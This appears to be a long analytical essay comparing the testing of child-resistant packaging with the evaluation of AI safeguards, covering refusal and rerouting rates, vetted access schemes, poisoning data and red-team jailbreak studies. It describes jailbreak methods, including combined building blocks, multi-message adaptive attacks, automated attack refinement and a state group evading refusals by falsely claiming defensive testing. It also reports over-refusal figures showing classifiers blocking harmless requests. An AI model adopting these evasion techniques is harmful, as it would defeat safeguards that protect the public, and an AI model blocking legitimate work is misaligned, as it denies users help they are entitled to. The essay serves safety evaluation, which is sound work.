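Anthropic's release of Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 showed how misleading the average can be. The model's classifiers covered cybersecurity, biology, chemistry and distillation, which is the use of a model's answers to train a rival. In the company's own apps, flagged requests went to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8, and the user got a notice. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that fewer than 5% of sessions were affected, but acknowledges that most biology and chemistry requests would go to the weaker model.

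Independent testers soon found that they couldn't fully evaluate the new model, because it kept refusing their questions or passing them on. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, collects their figures, which stand here beside the developer's own:

| Safeguard | Requests | Refused or rerouted | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifiers of January 2025 | 5,000 chatbot conversations | 0.38% (increase) | *Constitutional Classifiers* |
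| Classifiers of December 2025 | A month of Sonnet 4.5 traffic | 0.05% | Cunningham and colleagues |
| Fable 5 | All sessions | Under 5% | Anthropic |
| Fable 5 | Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index | About 8% | *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* |
| Fable 5 | Agents' Last Exam (long tasks) | About 35% | *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* |
| Fable 5 | Vals AI's biology and cybersecurity questions | Nearly 100% | *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* |

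The rates use different units, since a session can contain many requests. At a refusal rate of 0.05% per request, a session of twenty requests would have a 1% chance of at least one refusal. Even so, the range from under 5% to nearly 100% for the same model in the same month is mostly due to differences in who is asking.

Benchmark questions suit this purpose because testers know they are harmless, which nobody can be sure of with live traffic. But they are not a sample of real users' questions, so the 35% doesn't predict what any particular customer would experience.

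The testing company Vals AI scored Fable 5 in two ways on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. When Opus 4.8 answered the questions Fable 5 refused, the score was 93.18%, which ranked second. When refusals counted as failures, the score was 55.56%, which ranked 94th. The classifiers must therefore have blocked more than a third of the questions. On the company's overall index, however, counting refusals as failures lowered the score only from 75.14% to 74.92%, so someone who looked only at that index would have concluded that the safeguards barely affected users.

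Rerouting is clearly a milder failure than refusal, since the user still gets an answer, and on GPQA that answer was usually correct. The loss was more noticeable on Agents' Last Exam, where the pass rate was 22.8% on tasks Fable 5 handled alone and 17.6% on those where Opus 4.8 took over, although the diverted tasks may also have been harder.

*Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a "safety margin", a band of requests that Anthropic knows are probably harmless but chooses to block so that fewer harmful ones get through. Anthropic made this margin wider for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. Researchers at Amazon then found a way to make the model point out software vulnerabilities despite the safeguards. In response, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks their technique more than 99% of the time but also flags more routine coding and debugging.

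The August update looks more like a better mechanism. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), the company rewrote the rules it uses to train the biology classifier, described harmless uses in detail, and retrained it. Biology-related rerouting fell by about 85%. Anthropic says the new version still generally triggers on dangerous requests, but it published no before-and-after figure for resistance, so outsiders can't tell how much of the drop came from better recognition of harmless requests rather than leniency. The benefit went mainly to people with everyday questions, such as what a lab result means. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to a weaker model.

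Refusal rates don't capture every burden that safeguards place on legitimate users. Anthropic's help page *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* explains that the classifiers check everything the model reads, so a file or a search result can trigger a switch even if the user typed nothing suspicious. In a few categories, including biology, customers pay for a blocked request even when the block comes before any output. The charge is meant to disrupt coordinated attacks, but it also applies to a toxicologist whose legitimate question is blocked. Anthropic says these categories have the fewest false positives.

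The cleanest way to measure how much safeguards hinder legitimate users is to run the same model with and without them. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* page comes close to this comparison, because Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, both from November 2026, are the same model with different safeguards. On a benchmark of scientific research tasks, they scored nearly the same, with Fable at 74.6% and Mythos at 75.3%. The gap would probably be larger for protein design, but the page gives only the Mythos score for that.

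### Vetted access

A patient who can't open a child-resistant cap can ask the pharmacist for a plain one. If a classifier keeps blocking a security researcher's work, the researcher can apply for a model with looser safeguards. The pharmacist takes the patient's word, but AI developers ask for proof. A model with few safeguards could help someone attack anybody, while a plain cap mainly endangers children who come near the bottle.

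As of October 2026, Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* has three tiers. The lowest covers defensive work such as analysing malware. Individuals can apply with a government photo ID and possibly a live selfie, and Anthropic aims to answer within two days. The middle tier, for authorised break-in testing, accepts only organisations and allows each up to 75 users. Applicants have to document their security work, for example with staff certifications or a redacted test report. Anthropic aims to answer these applications within two weeks, but demand is causing delays. The top tier is for testing systems such as power grids, and Anthropic reviews those applications together with the US government. Anthropic forbids some activities in every tier, such as extortion and denial-of-service attacks, and approved users may still run into false refusals.

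Approval alone doesn't guarantee that a model will complete a user's requests. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports completion rates on an internal set of advanced security requests. The standard GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5%. Approved users in the first tier, Daybreak Blue, get the same model without the outer filters, and it completed 2.0%, because the model itself still refused. GPT-5.6-Cyber, which was trained for such work and is available in the second tier, completed 95.0%. These requests were well beyond what most defenders need, so Blue may still be useful to them, but a developer should measure usability separately for each tier, including the one it expects most applicants to use.

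Vetted access also leaves people out. Anthropic's cyber programme is not open to users on its free plan. OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* form is for organisations, which have to show that the research fits their institutional mission and that they have controls against misuse by insiders. An independent biologist with a good reason for access cannot apply through that form. There can also be a long wait before a scheme exists. Fable 5 came out in June 2026. In August, according to Anthropic's *Expanding support for scientists*, the company was still enrolling the first participants in its life-sciences programme, and other biologists had to use weaker models.

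These schemes depend on users having a credential instead of on their being less capable. Credentials can leak, so the developers care a lot about account security. OpenAI, for instance, has required hardware security keys for individual Daybreak accounts since September 2026.

### Choosing the usability panel

The 1995 revision suggests that, as a general rule, designers should test a safeguard's usability on the legitimate users who are least able to get through it. If it works for them, it will work for nearly everyone else, whereas a good result with average users is weak evidence that it works for the least able.

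The legitimate users most likely to fail with a child-resistant cap are people with weak or stiff hands, and for a CAPTCHA they would include people with poor eyesight. For an AI classifier, they are people whose requests look most like an attacker's, such as virologists, toxicologists and penetration testers. Their skill in the subject doesn't help them pass and may hurt. People who explain themselves badly probably belong on the panel too. For example, a nurse who types "how much of this would kill someone" may have an excellent reason but not think to give it.

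Testers need a reason unrelated to the cap being tested to remove someone from the panel. The Commission excludes people who can't open an ordinary cap but keeps those who fail only on the test cap. Testers of an AI safeguard can apply the same rule by giving the model the same requests with its safeguards off and discarding only the requests it still can't answer. Users who abandon the conversation after one refusal should count as failures, just like adults who give up on opening the bottle.

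The panel doesn't have to include everyone. The Commission set the upper age limit at 70, although it knew that people in their early seventies did worse, and left those who still couldn't open the package to use the plain cap. A developer can likewise limit which users the panel covers and send the rest to vetted access, provided that the scheme is already open and they are eligible for it. Each group the panel covers should then have to meet the pass mark separately, since an overall rate can hide a small group's failure.

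## How child-resistant packaging fails in homes

The laboratory tests measure what children and adults can do with a package while a tester watches. To learn what happens at home, researchers have to rely on death certificates, hospital records and calls to poison centres. Child-resistant packaging seems to have saved several hundred lives in the United States, but in many of the poisonings that still happen, the child did not have to open a cap.

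### What the packaging achieved

*Annual Report on Pediatric Poisoning Fatalities and Injuries* (Bragg, 2025) lists 216 American children under five who died of poisoning in 1972 and 42 in 1992. The rate fell from 12.64 to 2.15 per million. Child-resistant caps don't explain the whole decline, because children were also becoming less likely to die in other kinds of accident.

In *The safety effects of child-resistant packaging for oral prescription drugs* (1996), Rodgers, an economist at the CPSC, tried to separate the effect of the caps from other influences on child deaths. Rodgers calculated the yearly death rate from these drugs among children under five from 1964 to 1992, then used a regression model to estimate how far the rate fell, after the packaging requirement began in 1974, below what would be expected from prescription drug use and the long-term trend in safety.

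The estimate was 1.40 fewer deaths a year per million children (95% confidence interval 0.85 to 1.95). That comes to about 460 deaths averted by the end of 1992, or 45% below the projected level, which implies a rate of about 1.7 deaths per million instead of 3.1. Scaling the interval the same way gives roughly 280 to 640 deaths, or 27% to 63%, so the caps very probably saved lives, but how many is uncertain.

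The method's main weakness is that the requirement applied to the whole country at once, so there was no comparison group of children without caps. More data of the same sort would not fix this. If doctors got much better at treating poisoned children in the mid-1970s, for example, some of that gain could look like an effect of the packaging. CPSC's *Child Resistant Packaging Saves Lives*, a consumer leaflet, puts the lives saved at about 700 once aspirin is included. But it comes from the same agency and adjusts for much the same trends, so it is hardly independent confirmation.

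Cigarette lighters offer a better comparison. Since 1994, disposable lighters sold in the United States have had to resist at least 85% of a test panel of children, who are the same ages as those used to test packaging. *Study of the effectiveness of the US safety standard* (Smith, Greene and Singh, 2002) compared lighter fires started by children under five with those started by older children. The standard covers only the younger group, but other changes, such as a decline in smoking, should have affected both. The under-fives' share of the fires fell from 71% in 1985–87 to 48% in 1997–99. Adjusted for population, the number of fires they started was 58% lower than expected from the older children's record.

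Viscusi and Dalafave (2022) estimated from 1990–2019 hospital data that the standard reduced lighter injuries in the target age group by 71%. They also found fewer injuries among older children. If the mechanism also stopped some five- and six-year-olds, Smith and colleagues' comparison would understate the benefit.

### Why an 80% pass mark did not cut deaths by 80%

The pass mark is a share of children in a test, whereas the 45% compares two death rates. One reason they differ is that ordinary packages also stop a few children, though under 9% by the CPSC's estimate. If 91 children in 100 can open an ordinary package and 20 can open one that barely passes, the reduction is 78%. This baseline matters far more for lighters, because only 38% of children could work an ordinary one in a 1990 field study that Viscusi and Dalafave recount. When a lighter just meets its pass mark, 15% of children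 can still work it, so the reduction is only 61%.

How people use the packaging probably matters more. Consider every occasion on which a small child comes across medicine. Let c be the share of those occasions on which the medicine is in a properly closed child-resistant package, and r the share of children the package then keeps out. Parents who trust the caps may also leave medicine within reach more often, so let e be the proportional increase in such occasions. If ordinary packages stop nobody, the share of poisonings that remains after the caps arrive is

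(1 + e) × (1 − c × r).

With r at 80% and no change in parents' behaviour, a 45% reduction in deaths would mean that the medicine had a closed cap on 56% of occasions. Suppose instead that the cap was closed on 80% of occasions, but parents' carelessness raised the total number of occasions by 50%. Deaths would then be 1.5 × 0.36, or 54%, of their earlier level, close to the 55% that a 45% reduction leaves. Death records alone are therefore not enough to distinguish the two situations.

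The formula is still too simple. Most children who get into medicine are younger than those in the test panel and so less able to open a cap, but a child at home may have much longer than the test's ten minutes. Deaths also depend on how many tablets a child swallows and how soon somebody notices.

### The lulling effect

Economists have argued since the 1980s about how much safety caps reduce parents' caution. Viscusi (1984), in *The Lulling Effect*, proposed that the caps had made parents less careful. Some left the caps off because they were difficult to open, and others took the word "childproof" literally and stopped keeping the bottles out of reach. Viscusi also thought that people don't choose their precautions product by product, so parents who became less careful with safety-capped medicines also became less careful with bottles that had ordinary caps.

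The trend in aspirin poisonings did not change significantly after the requirement for aspirin took effect in 1972. Poisonings from painkillers rose from 1.1 per 1,000 children under five in 1971 to 1.5 in 1980. Growing sales explained some of the rise, but 47% of it was an unexplained upward shift that began in 1972. Viscusi estimated that there were 3,500 extra poisonings a year as a result, and reported a similar pattern for prescription drugs and for cleaning and polishing products. Wichita Liberty's *Regulations, even well-intentioned, may be dangerous*, a blog post that reprints the conclusion, reports these as 3,500 extra deaths. That can't be right, since Bragg lists only 73 child deaths from all poisons in 1980.

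Viscusi's *Consumer Behavior and the Safety Effects of Product Safety Regulation* (1985) again found no downward shift in poisoning rates for products with safety caps, and attributed this partly to parents leaving the caps off.

Other researchers reached different conclusions, even for aspirin. Clarke and Walton's *Effect of Safety Packaging on Aspirin Ingestion by Children* (1979) compared ingestions before the requirement with those two to three years after it, and estimated a reduction of 45% to 55% for baby aspirin and 40% to 45% for other aspirin. These estimates include any decline that was already under way, whereas Viscusi looked for a break in the trend, so the two results may conflict less than they seem to. In a 2002 study that allowed for other trends, Rodgers estimated that the packaging had lowered the death rate from aspirin by about a third.

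Deaths are better evidence than reported poisonings, because a death enters the records whether or not a parent calls a poison centre. If parents became more willing to call during the 1970s, reported poisonings would have risen even if the number of actual poisonings had stayed the same. But Rodgers's figures cover only prescription drugs, so they would not include a death from drain cleaner that happened because child-resistant caps on medicines had made a parent careless. A large effect of this kind seems unlikely, though, because child deaths from all poisons fell by two-thirds between 1972 and 1980.

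The most direct evidence of lulling comes from lighters. In the 1990 field study, which the manufacturer BIC commissioned, researchers gave child-resistant lighters to 200 households with young children. Parents' concern about lighter safety fell by 37%, and 48% of them thought parents would be less careful about where they left such lighters. But only 5% of the children could work the new lighter, so the researchers expected injuries to fall by at least half. The later hospital data are consistent with this. Viscusi and Dalafave conclude that the protection from the lighter mechanism outweighed any lulling, but they call the safety-cap rules counterproductive.

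That verdict on caps is hard to reconcile with the death figures. Suppose the cap is closed 80% of the times a child gets hold of a medicine bottle, and a closed cap stops 80% of children. Parents would have to become so careless that children got hold of bottles nearly three times as often before the benefit disappeared. The caps likely made some parents less careful, and anyone adding a safeguard should expect users to rely on it, but the most probable net effect was a substantial fall in deaths.

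### What callers told the poison centres

*Circumstances Involved in Unsupervised Solid Dose Medication Exposures Among Young Children* (Agarwal, Lovegrove and colleagues, 2020) looked at where children had found pills. From February to September 2017, five poison centres in Arizona, Florida and Georgia asked a short set of questions when people called because a child aged five or under had got into pills unsupervised. Of 7,252 eligible callers, 4,496 took part.

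In 71.6% of the cases the child was two or younger. The packaging test uses children of at least three and a half, so the typical child in these calls was well below the age at which one in five might open a barely passing cap. Many of them didn't need to. In 51.5% of cases involving prescription medicine, somebody had already taken the pills out of their original packaging:

| Medicine | Out of original packaging | In another container | Loose |
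|---|---|---|---|
| Anticonvulsants | 74.7% | 41.1% | 33.6% |
| Diabetes drugs | 67.6% | 33.8% | 33.8% |
| Heart and anti-clotting drugs | 65.5% | 30.8% | 34.7% |
| ADHD drugs | 64.2% | 14.9% | 49.3% |
| All prescription medicines | 51.5% | 17.4% | 34.1% |
| Non-prescription medicines that require child-resistant packaging | 25.2% | 6.3% | 18.9% |

People who take a drug every day for years often move it to a weekly pill organiser. Organisers made up two-thirds of the containers people moved medicine into, and sandwich bags another fifth. When the medicine belonged to a grandparent, the usual reason for moving it was to remember to take it. Parents were about as likely to say they wanted to travel with it as to say they wanted to remember it. Pills were mostly loose because they had fallen on the floor, somebody had left them out by accident, or somebody was about to take them. When the loose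 pill belonged to the child or a sibling, somebody was about to take it in 65.1% of cases. Opioids, which people often take only when in pain, were loose in 42.6% of cases.

Eight children suffered major effects, mainly from opioids and the blood-pressure drug clonidine. Four had found loose pills, two had taken pills from another container, and the source for the other two was not recorded. The number is small, but none of these cases is a confirmed failure of a closed cap.

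The study probably understates how often adults remove the pills. Caregivers may prefer to say the medicine was in its proper bottle. Agarwal and colleagues also note that callers from hospitals, who tend to report more serious cases, were less likely to take part.

The 51.5% figure is consistent with caps working well, because poison centres hear about the times when a child gets the medicine, not the times when a cap prevents it. The better caps work, the larger the share of reported poisonings that involve loose pills. Suppose that children come across medicine 1,000 times, 800 times under a closed cap that stops 95% of them and 200 times as loose pills that they always swallow. That produces 40 poisonings from capped bottles and 200 from loose pills, so loose pills cause 83% of the poisonings even though adults used the cap properly 80% of the time.

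By the same figures, a cap that stopped 99% of children would prevent 32 of the 240 poisonings, while getting adults to leave half as many pills loose would prevent 95.

### Three kinds of failure

A child may defeat the cap, an adult may disable it, or the hazard may reach the child by another route. All three have equivalents in AI:

| What happens | Example at home | Equivalent for an AI safeguard | Does the child test measure it? |
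|---|---|---|---|
| The child defeats the cap | A child bites through a closed bottle | A jailbreak | Yes |
| An adult disables the cap | Pills in an organiser, or a bottle left open | An approved user shares an account that has looser safeguards | No |
| The hazard takes another route | An illegal drug that never had a cap | An attacker switches to a less guarded model | No |

Nobody knows exactly how often children defeat closed caps at home. In the 2017 study, 42.4% of prescription cases involved pills in their original packaging, but that includes bottles that an adult had left open. *Paediatric poisoning fatalities*, a review of child deaths, cites evidence that more than half of poisonings still involve substances stored in compliant packaging, but this figure doesn't separate closed packaging from open packaging either. Age provides a clue, since 78.9% of children taken to hospital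 after getting into prescription pills in 2017–2020 were two or younger, according to *Trends in Emergency Department Visits for Unsupervised Pediatric Medication Exposures* (Lovegrove, Weidle and colleagues, 2023). Lovegrove and colleagues consider children that young unlikely to be able to open the packaging.

The adult test is relevant to whether people disable child-resistant packaging, since they are more likely to abandon a cap they find hard to use. But it doesn't test people while they are keeping track of six prescriptions or packing for a trip. Even when a cap is easy to use, people may move their tablets to a pill organiser because it shows whether they have taken that day's dose.

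The newest national figures show how total poisoning deaths can rise because of hazards that bypass child-resistant packaging. According to Bragg, poisoning killed 17 children under five in 2018, 59 in 2021, 97 in 2022 and 90 in 2023. Narcotics accounted for 66 of the 90 deaths in 2023, twice as many as in 2021. Deaths from everything else numbered 26 in 2021, 38 in 2022 and 24 in 2023, with no clear upward trend, so the rise in the total is not good evidence that the packaging suddenly stopped working. As of August 2026, CPSC's *Pediatric Poisonings*, the agency's list of its statistical reports, had nothing newer.

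Feldman (2024), in *Statement of Commissioner Peter A. Feldman*, attributes the narcotics deaths to smuggled fentanyl, a very potent opioid. The CPSC's staff did not name a cause, and the death certificate category doesn't separate illegal drugs from prescribed ones. Still, the death rate in 2023 was highest among babies under one, few of whom can open a bottle of any kind. Their rate was 7.06 per million, compared with 4.33 for children aged one to four.

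Emergency visits show a different pattern from deaths. Bragg estimates 67,000 visits in 2023 for medicines and household chemicals together, with a 95% interval of 48,200 to 85,800 and no statistically significant trend since 2021. For medicines alone, Lovegrove and colleagues estimate that visits by children aged five or under fell from about 66,000 in 2009 to 37,000 in 2020. Visits for prescription opioid pills fell by 54% and for benzodiazepines, a class of sedative, by 72%, while doctors prescribed less of both. Better caps can't explain why the fall was concentrated in drugs that had become scarcer in people's homes.

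Over the same period, visits for melatonin, a sleep aid, rose more than fivefold. *Notes from the Field*, a bulletin from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, reports that melatonin does not require child-resistant packaging and that about half of the visits involved flavoured gummies or chewable tablets. The standard for capped products could work as intended and still not cover a popular new product.

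### The records an AI safeguard would need

Rodgers could estimate the effect of caps without knowing how many children had tried to open one, because he had a reliable count of deaths, ten years of figures from before the requirement, and data on other things that had changed. A developer with records of attempts could calculate more directly what share succeeded. In either case, estimating the harm prevented requires projecting how much would have occurred without the safeguard.

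Developers' public misuse reports are most informative about individual cases of successful misuse and the harm they caused. Anthropic's threat intelligence report of August 2025 described a criminal who had used the company's coding agent to steal data from at least 17 organisations, sometimes demanding more than $500,000. In November 2025 the company reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used the agent against about thirty targets and had broken into a small number. The group defeated the safeguard by telling the model that it was doing defensive testing for a legitimate security firm. The number of targets doesn't show what share of the group's requests the model refused.

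OpenAI reported in October 2025 that it had disrupted more than 40 networks of malicious users since February 2024. That number would rise if misuse increased or if the company got better at finding it. Cunningham and colleagues published the share of requests that a classifier flags, which is closer to a count of attempts but includes false alarms and leaves out attacks the classifier missed. None of these publications estimates how much harm would have occurred without the safeguards.

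A developer could estimate how many attacks the classifier misses by having people review a random sample of the conversations it did not flag. If they found nothing harmful in 10,000, the true rate would probably be below 0.03%, by the standard rule that the 95% upper limit is about three divided by the sample size. That still allows for up to 300 harmful conversations in every million unflagged ones.

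The projected level is harder to estimate because a new model usually comes with its safeguards in place, so there is no earlier period without them. A developer that adds a classifier for one kind of misuse could get around this by also tracking a kind the classifier doesn't cover, as Smith and colleagues did with older children in the cigarette lighter study. If both kinds fall equally, the classifier probably wasn't the cause.

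This would suit fraud or extortion, which happen often enough to count. Rodgers's projected rate was around fifty deaths a year, so a fall of 45% was visible in the records. But if a catastrophe would happen about once a decade without a safeguard, there is a 37% chance of seeing none in ten years even if the safeguard does nothing. For harms that rare, developers have to rely on attempts and near misses.

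Each record should also include how the person got the harmful help, because different routes need different remedies. A better classifier may stop a jailbreak but won't help if an approved user has lent out an account. Switching to another model is the hardest route to detect, because the developer's own logs show only that the attacker stopped trying, which looks like a success. Finding out what happened next would take records from other developers, or from victims and the police.

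## Testing AI safeguards against attackers of different skill

Misuse records come only after the harm, so a developer also needs people to attack a safeguard before release. The child test for packaging can use a single panel because children of nearly the same age are fairly similar, but people who attack AI models differ much more in skill. Some retype a refused question a few times and give up, while others work in government teams with their own software. An average over both groups would be a poor measure of what either can do.

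Testers should try an AI safeguard against attackers of several skill levels and report a separate result for each level. They also have to specify the tools, time and budget at each level, because a beginner with good software may do better than an expert with ten minutes.

The model's settings matter too. Cisco's *Proprietary Problems*, a comparison of 15 models, reports that attacks spread over several messages succeeded almost 45 percentage points less often against Grok 4.1 Fast when its reasoning mode was on. A result for that model is hard to interpret without knowing which mode the testers used.

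If a safeguard has several layers, testers should also attack them separately, because testing only the finished product can miss a weak layer. *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (SecureBio, 2026) describes testing an OpenAI model with different safeguards switched off. With all of them on, the model refused every request in a set about evading screening. An early version without the outer classifiers rarely refused, so the classifiers had accounted for nearly all the refusals. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied a version that refused every request even without the classifiers.

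Finally, the tester has to define success in advance, because without an agreed definition nobody can settle whether an attack succeeded. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports that in June 2026 a hacker claimed to have jailbroken Claude Fable 5 soon after its launch, and Anthropic replied that it was not a real jailbreak.

### One set of attacks, four models

The nonprofit FAR.AI ran a test of this kind in July 2026 and described it in *AI Security Leaderboard*. Its researchers collected 67 building blocks for jailbreaks, mostly from public sources. These blocks can be combined into more than 100 million attacks. Software assembled 1,000 attacks at random, and one experienced red-teamer, a person who attacks systems to test them, specified another 500. FAR.AI used the same 1,500 attacks on flagship models from four companies.

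The attacks had to obtain help with harmful requests in five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber. Each domain had 72 requests. FAR.AI counted an attack as universal if it worked on at least 54 of them, or 75%, in at least one domain. To avoid running every attack on every request, the testers first tried each attack on eight requests per domain and kept it if it worked on at least four. They tried the remaining attacks on 24 new requests, again with a 50% threshold, and then ran those that passed on the full 72.

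FAR.AI also sent each request ten times without any jailbreak, which is roughly what an attacker with no skill would do. The results at the three levels were:

| Attacker | What FAR.AI counted | Grok 4.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeats the plain request ten times | Requests answered, out of 360 | 15 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Combines known techniques at random | Universal jailbreaks, out of 1,000 | 63 | 18 | 0 | 0 |
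| Chooses combinations from experience | Universal jailbreaks, out of 500 | 385 | 231 | 0 | 0 |

FAR.AI's Minimal Standard for Safeguards is a much stricter pass mark than the one for caps. A model passes only if none of these known or easily found attacks reliably makes it give operational help in the tested domains.

### What the attacker's experience is worth

Against Grok 4.5, 77% of the expert's attacks were universal, about 12 times the 6.3% rate for random attacks. Against Gemini 3.1 Pro, the rates were 46% and 1.8%, a factor of about 26. Someone picking attacks at random would need on average 16 attempts to find a universal one for Grok and 56 for Gemini, while the expert would need one or two for either.

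The difference between these levels measures the capability gap that the safeguard relies on. Gemini's safeguards defeat 98% of attacks when attackers choose at random, but would defeat only 54% if every attacker knew what the red-teamer knows. Testing at only one level would also misrepresent how Gemini compares with Grok, because Gemini was 3.5 times as hard to break for the random search but only 1.7 times as hard for the red-teamer. The test can't measure the gap for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, because no attack at either level succeeded.

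Much of the expert red-teamer's advantage came from knowing which attack building blocks work. According to *AI Security Leaderboard*, the expert's attacks reused a small set of effective ones and left out those that did nothing or made an attack worse. This knowledge probably fits on a page or two, so the gap could close quickly if somebody published it.

Random and expert attacks tended to succeed most often against the same models and in the same domains. Across the ten combinations of the two weaker models and five domains, the success rates of random and expert attacks had a rank correlation of 0.93, where 1 would mean an identical order. A developer can therefore use a low-effort random test to find where a safeguard is weak, though the test will badly understate how weak it is.

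The random search used for the novice level represents an unskilled person with good tools, since a real novice would not have FAR.AI's software. The expert level is based on a single person. Another red-teamer might have done much better or worse, and more attacks by the same person would not measure that difference.

The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, from the AI testing company Gray Swan, lists 4,508 participants in a public contest in November 2026, of whom only 1,179 broke any model's safeguards. Those 1,179 people succeeded 157,308 times in total, an average of about 133 each. Some of the others may have made only a few attempts, but ability was probably very unequal. The contest's overall success rate of 2.8% per attempt is therefore a poor guide to what either a typical participant or a very good one can do.

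Novices can copy a jailbreak that an expert has posted, so it makes sense to record how easy each one is to use as well as who found it. In November 2026, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, proposed a severity rating for jailbreaks. The rating grades them by the capability they give an attacker, their scope and their ease of deployment, according to Ferreira (2026) in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*.

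### Pricing a jailbreak

FAR.AI calculated its headline costs by dividing its spending on the random attacks by the number of universal jailbreaks they produced, which gave about $58 per jailbreak for Grok 4.5 and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Multiplying these averages by the number of jailbreaks gives a total search cost of roughly $3,700 for Grok and $5,000 for Gemini.

An attacker needs only one jailbreak, though, and ten small variations on the same trick are not really ten weaknesses. In an appendix, FAR.AI therefore estimated what an attacker would spend before finding the first. The estimate is roughly

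price per attempt × attacks tried before one succeeds × attempts per attack.

The middle term goes up if the successful attacks are near-duplicates, because an attacker is less likely to come across one of them early. The last term depends on how carefully the attacker checks. In FAR.AI's model, the attacker tries each attack on eight requests and drops it if fewer than four work. Survivors then face a total of 103 requests, which is enough to tell a 75% success rate from an 85% one with a 5% risk of wrongly accepting an attack and a 20% risk of wrongly rejecting one. The estimates are:

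| Domain | Grok 4.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical | $102 | $307 | Over $14,200 | Over $14,200 |
| Biological | Over $14,200 | Over $14,200 | Over $14,200 | Over $14,200 |
| Radiological and nuclear | $136 | $393 | Over $14,200 | Over $14,200 |
| Explosives | $164 | $316 | Over $14,200 | Over $14,200 |
| Cyber | $206 | $581 | Over $14,200 | Over $14,200 |

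If an attacker skipped the quick check on eight requests, the median cost across domains would rise from $164 to $925 for Grok and from $393 to $3,300 for Gemini. FAR.AI also varied the other assumptions, and the order of the models stayed the same.

The order of the domains is less stable. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI names cyber as Grok's weakest domain, at $24 for each jailbreak. But in the table, cyber is Grok's second most expensive domain, after biology, and chemistry is the cheapest. Buyers can use either measure to choose between models, but a developer deciding which domain to fix first should look at both.

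These amounts cover only the fees for using the model, not the attacker's working time, the cost of building a toolkit like FAR.AI's or the trouble of opening new accounts after a ban. They also depend on the developer's prices. If a company halved its price per request, jailbreaking its model would cost half as much even though the safeguards had not changed. Anyone tracking a safeguard over several years should therefore report the number of attempts as well as the dollar amount.

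### What zero successes show

None of the 1,000 random attacks was universal against Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, so the 95% upper bound on the share of such attacks that are universal is about 0.3%. If that share were p, the chance of finding none in n independent tries would be (1 − p)^n, which falls to 5% at a p of about 0.3% when n is 1,000. The bound is roughly three divided by the number of tries, and the same rule applies to a sample of conversations with nothing harmful in it.

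FAR.AI's building blocks allow more than 100 million combinations, so a rate of 0.3% would mean some 300,000 universal jailbreaks. Finding none in the test is compatible with that many. At that rate, an attacker trying combinations at random would still need several hundred attempts on average to find one.

The bound applies only to attacks drawn in the same way. The same formula gives 0.6% for the expert's 500 attacks, but the expert chose them deliberately, so this figure covers at most the sort of attack that this person would think of. The test gives no bound for attacks that use other building blocks.

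The $14,200 in the cost table comes from the same calculation. FAR.AI found no working attacks, so it assumed that about three in the sample could have worked, the most that this result allows with 95% confidence, and calculated the attacker's average cost from that. The figure is the same for Claude Fable 5 and Grok's biology safeguards because it mainly reflects how many attacks FAR.AI tried. If FAR.AI had tried ten times as many and still found none that worked, the figure would have been about ten times as high for the same model. It is also a lower bound on the average cost, so a lucky attacker could pay much less.

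Another reason for caution is that software decided which attacks had worked. When FAR.AI's staff checked 600 responses by hand, the automated judges had wrongly counted only 2.3% of failures as successes but had missed 23.6% of real successes. If the judges missed successes evenly, an attack would have to work on about 98% of requests to reach the recorded rate of 75% needed to count as universal. In biology the judges missed a third of successes, so even an attack that worked on every request would have been recorded at 67%, too low to count.

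The misses can't have been that even, because FAR.AI recorded ten universal biology jailbreaks against an older model, Grok 4.3. FAR.AI also notes that the judges missed about the same share of real successes for Gemini as for Grok, so the comparison between those two should hold. But the 200 responses checked from Anthropic and OpenAI models contained no real successes, so the miss rate is unknown for the two developers whose models scored zero, and the zeros in biology deserve the least confidence.

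FAR.AI says its result is "not a certificate of safety". A failure on this test is much more informative than a pass, since it shows that cheap, known methods are enough to get past the safeguards. FAR.AI's announcement still gives the July figures, although all four companies have since released newer models and FAR.AI plans to add new models as they come out.

### Attacks that adapt to the target

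FAR.AI fixed all of its attacks in advance. It left out attacks that adapt to the target's responses, although it acknowledges that these can work especially well against the best-defended models. Each adaptive attack takes many queries, and FAR.AI lacked the resources to run that many across its whole set of attacks and requests. An attacker who wants only one jailbreak doesn't need to cover the whole set, so a method that is impractical for a broad survey may be practical for them.

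Cisco's comparison shows how much a result can depend on whether the attacker sends one message or several. Single-message attacks succeeded 2.2% of the time against Claude Opus 4.5 and 2.7% against GPT-5.4. When the attacker could build on earlier answers, the rates were 11.2% and 24.7%. For Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4.1 Fast, they rose by more than 54 percentage points. Amazon's three Nova models were harder to break over several messages, so testers need to run both kinds of attack. Cisco sells security products and has an interest in alarming figures, but that would not explain why some models did better against the longer attacks.

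*A red-team study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 models* (2026) gives similar evidence for one of the models that scored zero with FAR.AI. The study used 7,826 harmful requests and had a panel of three other models check every apparent success. Disguising a request in a fixed way had almost stopped working, and most of the attacks that still succeeded adapted step by step.

Software can adapt attacks, which lowers the skill an attacker needs. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* reports that government testers built a system that improves attacks automatically and used it to turn a moderately effective jailbreak into a universal one. A test panel of only fixed attacks would have recorded the original jailbreak as a narrow failure.

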